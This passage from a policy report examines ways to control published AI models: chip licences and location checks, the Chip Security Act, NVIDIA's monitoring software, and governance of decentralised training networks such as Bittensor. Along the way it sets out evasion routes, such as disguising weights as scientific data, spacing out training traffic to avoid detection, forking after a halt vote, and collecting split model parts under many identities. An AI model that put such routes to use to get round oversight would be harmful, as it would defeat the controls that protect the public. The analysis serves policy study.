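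A list of approved models comes closest to solving the problem but is much harder to enforce. A chip could calculate a hash of a model's weights and refuse to run any file that was not on the list. But a hash identifies only exact copies, so a hospital that adapted an approved model to its own records would need approval again. A list of banned models would not require this, but it would be as easy to evade as a hosting platform's hash checks.

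The chip would also have to detect that it was running a language model. Language models mainly multiply large tables of numbers, as do programs that forecast the weather or simulate molecules. A user could therefore present a banned model's weights as data for an approved scientific program. To prevent this, the authority would have to approve every program as well as every model, and ensure that no approved program could perform a banned model's calculations. This would end most independent software development on those chips.

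### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari rates 20 kinds of hardware control, from some that organisations can use now to others that exist only as ideas. Ansari draws the ratings from published research and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. Some of these controls would have little effect on a model whose weights are already public.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating in April 2026 | Likely effect on a published model |
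|---|---|---|
| Suspending cloud customers | Usable now | Stops copies on that provider's machines |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Discourage some users and help investigators |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term in software | Show whether chips have moved, but not what they run |
| Licences that switch chips off | Need research and development | Could stop any model on a chip, including harmless ones |
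| FlexHEG | Needs research and development | Could enforce detailed rules if chips could recognise the model |
| Limits on connections between chips | Speculative | Hinder new training more than use |
| Training that several parties must approve | Speculative, with no prototype | None on existing weights |

Location checks have since progressed further than the other controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for them, reports working prototypes on H100 chips, and NVIDIA has begun requiring some customers to use its own software.

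Ansari thinks governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as international nuclear inspections do, rather than make it impossible. This is a sensible standard for a treaty between governments, which can respond when they find a broken seal. It offers less protection against a criminal with 20 chips in a warehouse, because an inspector is unlikely to visit.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed for this. Eastland reports that the text had changed little, but Congress still had to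 pass the defence bill.

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or account for advanced chips sent abroad. A June version published by the House Rules Committee (2026) gave the department one year after enactment to impose the requirement. An earlier draft accepted several methods, including inspections, companies' own certifications and signal-based location checks. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that signal-based checks are the hardest to evade.

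In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the Act's sponsors, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

The Act would help officials find chips but not disable them. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan also included stopping unlicensed chips from starting. He now intends to propose next year that each advanced chip must verify a licence before it comes online. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that an earlier draft of the Act excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. People who run small models on gaming computers would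 therefore not notice the law, nor would most people who run large ones in an approved data centre.

### What NVIDIA's software can do

NVIDIA introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centres monitor their chips. By early November 2026 it was requiring new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use the software, according to *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026). On 30 November it announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. NVIDIA said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the hundreds of thousands in NVIDIA's own cloud service.

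A small program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to NVIDIA's service, which estimates the chips' location partly from network delays. Each chip also signs a description of its firmware and settings, which NVIDIA compares with the expected values, as it explains in a technical post. These checks run daily or on demand. They work on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The rest of the software does work on Hopper chips.

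Of the five enforcement steps, Fleet Intelligence covers the identity and firmware checks. The program on the server can only read data, so it cannot impose a licence or refuse to run a model. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not announced a penalty for providers that fail to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the number of chips covered does not show how well the software prevents diversion.

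A chip that stops reporting may have been smuggled, but it may also have failed or lost its connection. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 chips stop reporting in a year for innocent reasons and smugglers take another 200. Inspectors would have 5,200 chips to investigate, fewer than 4% of them smuggled. They could narrow the search by looking for many chips that stopped reporting from one site at the same time. A copied identity would be easier to spot if the same chip seemed to report from two distant places at once.

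### Chips already in use

A law that required enforcement hardware would take years to have much effect. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for leading companies to develop it, followed by 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If Congress passed such a law at the start of 2027, the new chips would become widespread at some time between:

2027 + 1.5 + 4 = mid-2032

2027 + 4 + 4 = 2035

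Many unrestricted chips would still be running when the new type became widespread. Suppose 5 million are running when the new type goes on sale, and "widespread" means owners have retired four-fifths of them after four years. The remaining million could run 50,000 copies of Kimi K3 at 20 chips each. If owners kept retiring chips at the same rate, those left after another four years could still run 10,000 copies.

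The delay matters less for training than for running published models. A developer at the frontier wants the newest chips, so old ones soon become a small share of the computing power it could use. But a published model will need no more hardware in 2035 than it does now, so an old chip that can run it will remain just as useful to an attacker. Buyers who expected a law could also stock up on unrestricted chips before it took effect.

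Software can add controls to some existing chips sooner. The location prototypes run on the H100, and a manufacturer could release firmware that requires a licence. But owners could decline to install it, and those with something to hide would be the most likely to do so.

The law would also need most manufacturers to cooperate. Ansari expects the opportunity for such a law to shrink if production of advanced chips spreads beyond the few companies that now dominate it, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. A manufacturer outside the agreement could sell unrestricted chips and advertise their lack of controls.

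### Who holds the signing keys

Chip licences would bring back a central party, because somebody has to sign them, and the signer could block far more than dangerous models. A government in that position could refuse to renew licences in a rival country, shutting down its banks and hospitals along with its weapons laboratories. It could also favour its own companies or demand that chips reject models that criticised it. A university in a country under sanctions might lose access to computing unrelated to weapons. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones, because many states would not accept foreign power over their computers.

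A single key is also a security risk. Anyone who stole it could license any use, and in Petrie's design the key that checks signatures is permanently built into the chip, so the manufacturer could not replace it with an update. Even without the key, an attacker could disable chips by blocking the licensing service until the chips' licences ran out.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences should require approval from all of a group of governments, or from a majority. Threshold key-sharing could enforce this, since no single government would hold the complete key. Unanimity is a poor choice for a licence that expires, because any one member could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If each of nine governments has a 2% chance of refusing in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

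1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 17%

If nine key holders decide by majority and each has a 10% chance of being absent, as in the earlier example, a single renewal fails about 0.09% of the time. But chips that need a new licence every month need 120 renewals in ten years, which raises the chance of at least one failure to about 10%. A grace period of a few months would make an accidental shutdown very unlikely, but it would also let a dangerous user carry on for those months.

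The group could instead let chips run unless a majority orders them to stop. A few absent members would then cause no harm, and a hostile government could not stop the chips by itself. But a chip without an internet connection would never receive the order, and someone running a dangerous model would have a strong reason to disconnect it. This system is the better choice if the group fears a wrongful shutdown more than a missed one, as it probably should for chips that also serve hospitals and banks.

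Sharing the licence key does not help if one company can still change the firmware that checks it. The governments would also need joint control over firmware updates, and their own experts would have to inspect the design and a sample of the finished chips. Ansari notes that researchers have outlined proposals for shared control but have not settled who would sign, how the group would manage its keys or what would happen when a member did not respond.

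Membership may be the hardest of these to settle. A majority of allied governments could outvote a rival as easily as one government could exclude it, so China would have little reason to trust a group led by the United States, and the United States would have little reason to trust one led by China. Countries with no vote would be buying chips that others could switch off. Those that could afford to make their own would have a strong reason to do so, and the more of them succeeded, the fewer chips the group would control.

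## Models trained by networks without a central operator

Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips in one place, so a government can find the company that runs them. Several projects now train models on computers that belong to different people and exchange data over the internet. If nobody were in charge of such a project, a government would have no single developer to persuade or fine.

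Kryś and colleagues reserve the term "decentralised training" for projects in which many parties contribute computers and no central organisation coordinates them. They use "distributed training" for a company training one model across several of its own sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. Such a company can still test the model and withhold the weights. In mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised project. A project might still rely on one server to combine everyone's work, for example, or on one organisation to assign the tasks.

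### Training with rare exchanges

In ordinary training, many chips work on different pieces of text and combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method that needs far fewer exchanges:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy separately for a set number of steps, using different text.
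3. Each calculates how much its weights have changed. This list of changes is its update.
4. The participants exchange updates and average them.
5. They all apply the average to the copy they started with, and begin the next round from the result.

For example, a weight might start a round at 0.50 and end it at 0.56, 0.53 and 0.50 on three participants' copies of the model. The average change is 0.03, so all three start the next round with 0.53. DiLoCo also carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds, which helps the shared model keep improving in a consistent direction.

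If the participants exchange updates every 500 steps instead of after each one, they communicate 500 times less often. Kryś and colleagues give 500 as roughly the largest reduction such methods achieve. In the training of INTELLECT-1, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, 38 minutes passed between exchanges. Participants could lengthen the interval further to make it harder for a cloud provider to notice from the traffic that a customer's machines were part of a larger training run.

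Compression reduces the traffic again. The makers of Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Every number sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

That makes an update about 146 times smaller, or roughly 2 gigabytes instead of 288. Participants kept a record of the changes they had not sent and added most of them to the next update, so little was lost. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, which kept the chips busy about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's exchanges took 8.3 minutes, and its chips were busy about 82% of the time.

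### How far behind the models are

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest decentralised training run so far. At least 70 participants contributed, averaging about 17 per round. The team compared the resulting model with two earlier decentralised models and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centres.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | MMLU score |
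|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research's Psyche network) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B's developers ran these tests on their rivals' models themselves. The version of Consilience they tested came from the first run of an unfinished project. On several other tests, Covenant-72B did slightly worse than Llama 2. Roughly matching Llama 2 is a technical achievement for a model trained on computers connected over the internet, but Meta had released that model 32 months earlier. By comparison, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by only 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

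Part of the gap comes from the amount of computing. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token, Covenant-72B took:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 calculations

The largest Chinese models used about 42 times as much training compute as Covenant's. To match them in the same time, a network like Covenant's would need about 700 participants instead of 17, if each added participant contributed as much as the original ones. Each of Covenant's participants needed at least eight B200 chips, so the larger network would need about 5,700 data-centre chips. Controls on chips could therefore still slow a large decentralised training run.

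Some projects use cheaper hardware. According to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release for a conference, a team called Chutes announced a training run for an 8-billion-parameter model on gaming chips and put its cost at $6,500. A model of that size is far from the frontier.

Someone who wants a dangerous model today would do better to download GLM-5.3 than to join one of these projects. That could change if more developers withheld their weights, which is when Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter most. They note that it suits further training of an existing model, which needs less communication than training from scratch. A network could add new abilities to the last strong model published. Prime Intellect tried further training with INTELLECT-2, but the result seemed to do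 worse than the model it started from, and the reason is unclear.

### The case for training this way

The main argument for decentralised training is political. Open weights already make people less dependent on large AI companies, but a company usually still decides what to train and what the model should refuse. If many small contributors could train a good model together, they could make those decisions themselves and own the model jointly.

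Decentralised training could also use data that its owners will not hand over. Hospitals in several countries could each train a copy of a model on their own patients' records and share only the updates. The updates can still reveal something about the records, so the hospitals would need further protection.

Networks without a central operator might have access to a lot of computing power. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, although much of this kind of hardware would be poorly suited to training language models.

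So far participation has been narrower than the ideal, since few people own eight B200 chips. Allen and colleagues add that the industry has mostly tried to show that decentralised training is possible, and has not yet rigorously compared its costs with those of ordinary training. Large companies can also adopt any improvement in the methods, so decentralisation may not narrow their lead. It could still give people an alternative that is good enough for many purposes. A ban would take that alternative away to prevent a danger that present networks are too weak to pose.

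### What remains central

Prime Intellect approved the participants in INTELLECT-1, and the Psyche run also admitted only approved participants. The organisers of either project could have excluded someone or stopped admitting people.

Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B without approval, but other functions remained centralized. A program called a validator scored participants' updates and chose at most 20 for each round. Participants stored their updates with the American company Cloudflare, which could have closed their accounts, although they could then have moved to another provider. The project team prepared the training text, adjusted the settings when progress stalled and did the final fine-tuning outside the network.

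A project can best limit a model's dangerous knowledge by choosing the text it trains on. Covenant's validator measured how much each update improved the model's predictions. To catch participants who copied others' work, it penalised those whose updates helped more with randomly chosen text than with the text assigned to them. A project that had filtered dangerous biology from its training text could use the same check to make it harder for participants to train on something else. But the validator could not detect whether a useful update also made the model better at writing exploits.

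### What a consensus protocol can settle

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for contributing to AI projects. Such a network needs a record of who did the work and who has been paid, and its members must be able to trust that record even if some of them lie. Computers that do not trust one another can agree on a shared record by following a procedure called a consensus protocol.

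The classical rule, which goes back to work by Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport in 1980, is that a network needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones. With 100 participants, up to 33 can lie or disappear. The reasoning is easiest to follow if each decision requires 67 votes. The 67 honest participants can reach that number without the others. Two conflicting decisions would both need 67 votes, so the two groups of voters would share at least:

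67 + 67 − 100 = 34 members

At most 33 of those can be faulty, so at least one honest participant would have had to vote both ways, which honest participants would not do.

On an open network, one person can register thousands of accounts, so giving each account one vote would be useless. Many networks instead weight votes by stake, the amount of cryptocurrency a member has locked up. The guarantee then fails if dishonest members hold a third or more of the stake.

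The members can use such a record for votes, completed work, deposits and payments, but not to establish that a model is safe. Allen and colleagues describe programs called oracles, which bring outside information to a blockchain. An oracle can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, a network could prove that a named laboratory signed a test report for a particular file, but the laboratory might have tested badly. A blockchain also cannot control a copy of the weights on someone's own computer.

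### A release rule that a network could adopt

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* suggests a starting point for rules without a central authority. In it, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. The lasting ones tended to have clear membership, monitors who answered to the members, penalties that grew with the offence and cheap ways to settle disputes. A training network could adopt a rule along these lines:

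1. Before training starts, members vote on a plan. It names the training data, the amount of computing, the dangerous abilities to test for and a limit for each.
2. Everyone who joins puts down a deposit.
3. The network records each participant's accepted work but holds back part of the payment.
4. At set points, training pauses while independent testers examine the latest version, including how it behaves after hostile fine-tuning. They publish their results with a hash of the file they tested.
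5. The network releases the payments once the tests have taken place. If the model exceeds a limit, training ends, but honest participants still receive their money.
6. Members who break the plan lose a payment for a minor offence, and their deposit and membership for a serious one. They can appeal to a panel.
7. Members with a third of the votes can halt training at any time. Resuming it takes two-thirds.

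Payment should depend on whether the tests took place and not on their results, because otherwise every participant would profit from a false pass.

In the fishing communities Ostrom studied, people who took too much soon harmed their neighbours, so the neighbours had good reason to watch them. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the network that trained it, so the network's members have less reason to enforce the rule. Outside testers and a few votes for outsiders, such as public health agencies, would help.

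A more basic difficulty is that participants receive the weights during training. Each participant in Covenant-72B held a complete copy, anyone with the hardware could join, and the team published intermediate versions. The weights of such a model are in effect public from the first round. A test at the end would come too late, so testers would have to stop the run while the model was still well below the danger limit.

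Deposits can discourage participants from leaking a copy, but only if someone can catch them. If a participant could sell a dangerous model for $100,000 and had a 10% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed:

$100,000 ÷ 0.1 = $1 million

Few of the small contributors the network is meant for could afford that. In practice the chance of catching the culprit may be even lower, because all participants start each round with identical weights, so a leaked file does not show who leaked it.

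### Who holds the votes

Voting by stake gives control to whoever owns the most cryptocurrency. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined nearly two years of records from 64 subnets, the separate projects within Bittensor. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets (accounts that hold the currency) held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

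Requiring two-thirds of the votes would not stop a group with 90% of them, and the other members could not reach the third needed to halt training. Lui and Sun propose a cap on the stake that counts for each wallet, which would force a group seeking a majority to recruit more wallet holders. But a rich member could divide the money among many wallets, so the cap would be reliable only with identity checks, which anonymous contributors would object to.

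Lui and Sun also found that stake predicted rewards much better than performance did, so a rule that relies on payments to reward good conduct may work poorly. They work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Their data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, and the concentration may have fallen since then.

Control over the software matters more than votes. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* explains that the Rao Foundation runs the computers that maintain Bittensor's blockchain. Any two of three key holders can pause the blockchain or change its software without a vote by the members. All three work for a separate organisation, the Opentensor Foundation, which has not published their names. A co-founder's plan from June 2026 aims for full decentralisation by about December 2027. Until then, any two of the key holders could impose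 or suspend a release rule.

The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of the network. He alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets, removed the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawn support for its infrastructure and sold tokens to pressure it.

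The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied he could suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because they were not running, and that this affected their payments just as anyone's sale would. He also admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person key. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations.

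Even if Steeves's account is entirely right, a large holder could reduce a project's income by selling tokens, without breaking any rule. A rich member could put the same pressure on a project that insisted on safety tests. Covenant AI could also leave whenever it wanted, and Bittensor could not have taken the model back because its weights were already public under a permissive licence.

### False and mistaken test reports

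Bittensor compares validators' scores with a median weighted by stake, reduces scores that are too far above it, and pays validators more when they are close to the consensus. This makes it harder for one dishonest validator to favour a friend, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a model is dangerous, because if four testers find nothing and a fifth gets the model to write a working exploit, the fifth may have tried harder.

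A better rule would let a minority of testers stop the run. Suppose there are seven, each with a 60% chance of finding a real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and that their errors are independent:

| Alarms needed to stop training | Chance of catching a real danger | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 99.8% | 30% |
| 2 of 7 | 98% | 4.4% |
| 4 of 7 | 71% | 0.02% |

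Requiring two alarms looks like a good compromise. It also makes bribery expensive, because someone who wanted to hide a danger that all seven testers had found would have to bribe six of them. These figures would be worse if the testers all used the same questions or depended on the same sponsor.

Some kinds of fraud are easier to prevent. A protected chip could attest that a tester ran a particular test on the file with the published hash, so the tester could not invent the results. A dishonest tester could still choose an easy test. To discourage this, the network could hold back part of each tester's fee for a year and pay it only if nobody had shown that a competent test would have found the danger. But that evidence would often emerge only after someone had misused the model.

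### When a minority carries on

Members who lose a vote can copy the software and the weights and continue on their own, which is called a fork. In 2016 most users of the cryptocurrency Ethereum changed its record to return money that a thief had taken from an investment fund. A minority rejected the change and kept the old record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

For a training network, a fork after a vote to halt may cost only time. Suppose that 20 equal participants stop a 100-day run after 80 days, and seven of them carry on. They have 20 days of the original network's work left, which will take them:

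20 × 20 ÷ 7 ≈ 57 days

They would lose their deposits and have to replace the validator and the shared storage. This might deter people who joined for the money, but not a state or a criminal group that joined to obtain the model. A finished model, unlike a breakaway currency, is useful even to a single owner.

The majority could make a fork less attractive by halting early, when most of the work remains. It could also warn hosting platforms and testers about the last version that everyone received. People will notice a fork that recruits new members in public. If seven participants continue in private, the only sign may be that they all left soon after the vote, and honest members who were merely disappointed might also leave then.

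Trying to rule out forks altogether would be a mistake, because the ability to leave also protects members from whoever controls the network. Covenant AI used that ability when it left Bittensor.

### Splitting a model among participants

A network could avoid leaks and private forks if no participant ever held the whole model. The start-up Pluralis Research describes a way to do this in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2025). Each participant holds only some of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and passes its results to whoever holds the next layers.

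By itself this would only slow a thief down, since someone could collect the parts one at a time. Pluralis therefore changes the parts regularly in ways that cancel out. If one participant multiplies a number by 2 and the next multiplies it by 5, the result is 10 times the original. If they change their multipliers to 4 and 2.5, the result is the same. A thief who combined the old 2 with the new 2.5 would get 5. Real layers use tables of numbers, or matrices, but the principle is similar. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights on either side of a boundary and T is a random matrix that has an inverse, then:

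W₂ × W₁ = (W₂ × T⁻¹) × (T × W₁)

One participant stores T × W₁ and the other stores W₂ × T⁻¹, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and T is an invertible matrix that the network chooses. When the network chooses a new T, parts stolen before the change no longer work with parts stolen after it. Replacing the shares of a threshold key protects the key in much the same way.

Pluralis tested the method on models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. Ten thousand changes left their predictions almost unaffected. A thief who combined mismatched parts and repaired them by retraining needed at least 60% of the text required to train a model from scratch. Filtered protein models were far easier to restore, recovering after less than half a per cent of their original training. But Pluralis tested its own invention on small models, and other teams may find better attacks.

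The method also assumes that nobody holds all the parts at the same time. Several participants need to hold each part, in case some disconnect, and on an open network one person can join under many names. Suppose the model has 20 parts with 10 holders each, and the network assigns parts at random. If an attacker controls a share s of the participants, the chance of having at least one copy of every part is about:

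(1 − (1 − s)^10)^20

An attacker who controls 10% of the participants has about a 0.02% chance of success. That chance rises to 10% if the attacker controls 20% of the participants, and to 56% if the attacker controls 30%. If the network reassigned the parts often, the attacker would get many more chances. Splitting therefore works best where members have proved who they are or have a lot to lose, but such a network is less open than its supporters might want.

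Even if a model is split up for training, whoever reassembles it can copy it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) divides a model into blocks that participants can train separately, so that each needs less memory. In small experiments, the resulting model performed almost as well as an ordinary one, but quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time. In the paper's shared training run, a coordinator averaged the updates and assembled the complete model, so it could have copied the model.

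Even if nobody could extract the weights, people could still misuse the model by sending it harmful requests. They could not remove its refusals in private, but they could try to trick it into complying, or train another model on its answers. The participants who hold the first layers receive the requests and could filter them. But if ten participants held those layers, a user would need to find only one who did not filter. Without an operator, nobody could ban the user either, unless the network's members had agreed on a way to do so.

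Kryś and colleagues worry that a model which many anonymous people train and run together might be impossible to shut down. In principle, participants can shut down a split model, because it stops working if everyone holding any one part leaves. In the example above, that would take 10 of the 200 participants, but all 10 would have to hold the same part and agree to leave. The others could retrain the missing layers, which would take time and computing power. If nobody had already assembled a complete copy, participants could withdraw a dangerous model even after people had begun using it, which no developer can do with published weights.
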